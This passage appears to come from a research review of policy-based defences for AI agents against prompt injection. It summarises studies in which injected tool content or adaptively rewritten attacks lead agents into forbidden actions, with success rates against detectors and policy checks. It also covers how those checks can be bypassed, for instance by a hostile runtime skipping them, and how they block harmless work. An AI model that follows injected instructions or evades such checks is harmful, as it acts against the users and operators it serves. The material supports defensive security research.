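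*Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates a fully compromised model. The test program inserts a malicious call from the AgentDojo benchmark after the agent's first legitimate tool call, so the result hardly depends on how well the model resists persuasion. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded. In four of those 18, the policy's list of forbidden combinations of actions was incomplete. No attempt to send private data out succeeded.

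Lee and Lee tested a rule that removed named fields from a tool's output. It kept protected values from the model in all 105 cases, whereas the same rule in a prompt failed in all 105. But when the protected value appeared outside the named fields, the model received it in all seven cases. For example, a rule that hides the "card number" field doesn't hide a card number that a customer types into a message.

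Vague requests make all of this harder. *ActGov* (2026) points out that policy-based defences work less well when the legitimate target of an action has to come from outside content. If an employee tells the agent to "pay whatever the supplier's email asks for", the real account number and a thief's would both arrive by email. A policy needs another source, such as a list of known suppliers, to tell them apart.

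### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, so a defence can learn to recognise them without resisting other attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model rewrite each attack repeatedly. That model received only the number of times each version had succeeded, and used it to guess what kind of defence was active and try something new.

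Five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent close to zero, but only Progent did so against the rewritten attacks. The success rate against PIGuard, a program that tries to detect injected text, rose from 0% to 28%. Progent doesn't have to recognise an attack, because its rules apply to the resulting tool call. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much better when the user let the content the agent was reading determine the action.

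*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a similar result for agents built on diffusion models, which produce text by gradually refining a whole passage. No adaptive attack succeeded when the policy was fixed before the attack began. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios. An attacker could still steer the agent among permitted actions under the fixed policy, a weakness that also remained in SecureClaw.

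These attacks came through text, and AutoDojo explicitly assumes an honest runtime, so these tests don't cover a runtime or tool server that becomes malicious.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test with outside attackers, using a design developed by Uchibeke's company, APort. People competed for a $5,000 bounty by trying to talk an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. The contrast is good evidence of how much depends on the policy, but weaker evidence about the software that enforces it. The design also relies on the runtime to call the check before every action, and a hostile runtime could skip that call.

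As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the results for SecureClaw or Santos-Grueiro's design, or an adaptive attack on either. Nobody seems to have reported how often such checks fail or block legitimate work in ordinary business use, either. Progent has had more outside testing, by several groups.

Shu, whose work on lapsed approvals came up earlier, built a version of Santos-Grueiro's design and found that 44.5% of its completed actions were invalid. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and executor. If so, the result suggests that another team could follow the published description and still build a system that completes many invalid actions, but it isn't evidence against the original.

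### Delay

The measured delays aren't directly comparable, because each study timed a different part of the process.

| What the researchers timed | Delay |
|---|---|
| Uppala's filtering proxy, per request for the tool list | 1.5 ms (median) |
| Santos-Grueiro's check, compared with a simpler direct check | 0.17 to 0.63 ms extra |
| Santos-Grueiro's whole path, from check to completed change | 47 to 57 ms |
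| Uchibeke's policy check | 53 ms (median) |
| SecureClaw's policy check | 15 ms (average) |
| SecureClaw's policy check, split between two evaluators | 149 ms (average) |

Ma and Schmid put a typical model response time at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. Over 20 tool calls, Uchibeke's checks would add about one second and SecureClaw's split version about three. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice either delay. Most of these tests ran on one computer or within one data centre, so checks that use a distant service would take longer.

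### Lost tasks and blocked work

SecureClaw's agent completed 59 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 68 without a defence. That result depends on trusted code that turns placeholders such as EMAIL_REF_3 back into real addresses for the tools and the scorer. In repeat runs, the agent completed 45 tasks with this conversion switched off, down from 55 with it on. The loss was larger under CaMeL, and also when Tong and colleagues allowed only exact matches with an approved list.

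Some refusals have no safety benefit. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, an approval covered one version of the whole ticket, so a change to any field voided it. This caused 16 refusals after changes to fields the model hadn't read. Tying the approval to only the relevant fields would avoid these refusals, but someone has to decide which fields are relevant.

Approved changes can also fail when several programs compete for the same record. When 16 programs tried to change the same ticket at once, each with approval for the current version, one succeeded and the other 15 were refused because the first change had created a new version. Longer-lasting approvals don't prevent this. When each program had its own ticket and ran as a separate process, at least 95% of the changes went through, even with reservations that lasted only a tenth of a second.

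A refusal is less disruptive if the agent can find a permitted way to finish the task. In Santos-Grueiro's study of service tasks, each model had 42 protected runs in which a permitted way existed. GPT found it in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In all 13 of Fable's failures, its provider had refused to answer.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

The connecting code can be short. Santos-Grueiro needed 187 lines to connect the check to LangChain and about 100 for each of three test services. The effort of deciding what the rules should cover is harder to measure, and none of these studies reports how many hours it took.

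Labelling sensitive data is part of that work. Ma and Schmid tested a program that uses field names and context to decide which fields to protect. It found 99.2% of the protected fields but missed at least one field in 117 of 996 tasks. A more cautious version that used only the data's structure produced no leaks, and the agent still completed 86% of the tasks. Protecting too many fields therefore seems less harmful than protecting too few.

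The labels also need protection after they are written. Lee and Lee study networks in which companies exchange trade documents under agreed policies. They made 90 single changes to one such agreement and tested each on 344,512 possible requests. Six of the changes only relabelled a field, for example as less sensitive. All six altered what the policy permitted, but an automatic reviewer approved them because it compared the old and new policy texts, which were identical.

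Lee and Lee would have a person review such changes. They estimate that a central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating companies, depending on the workload. They haven't measured how often those reviewers would catch a harmful change.
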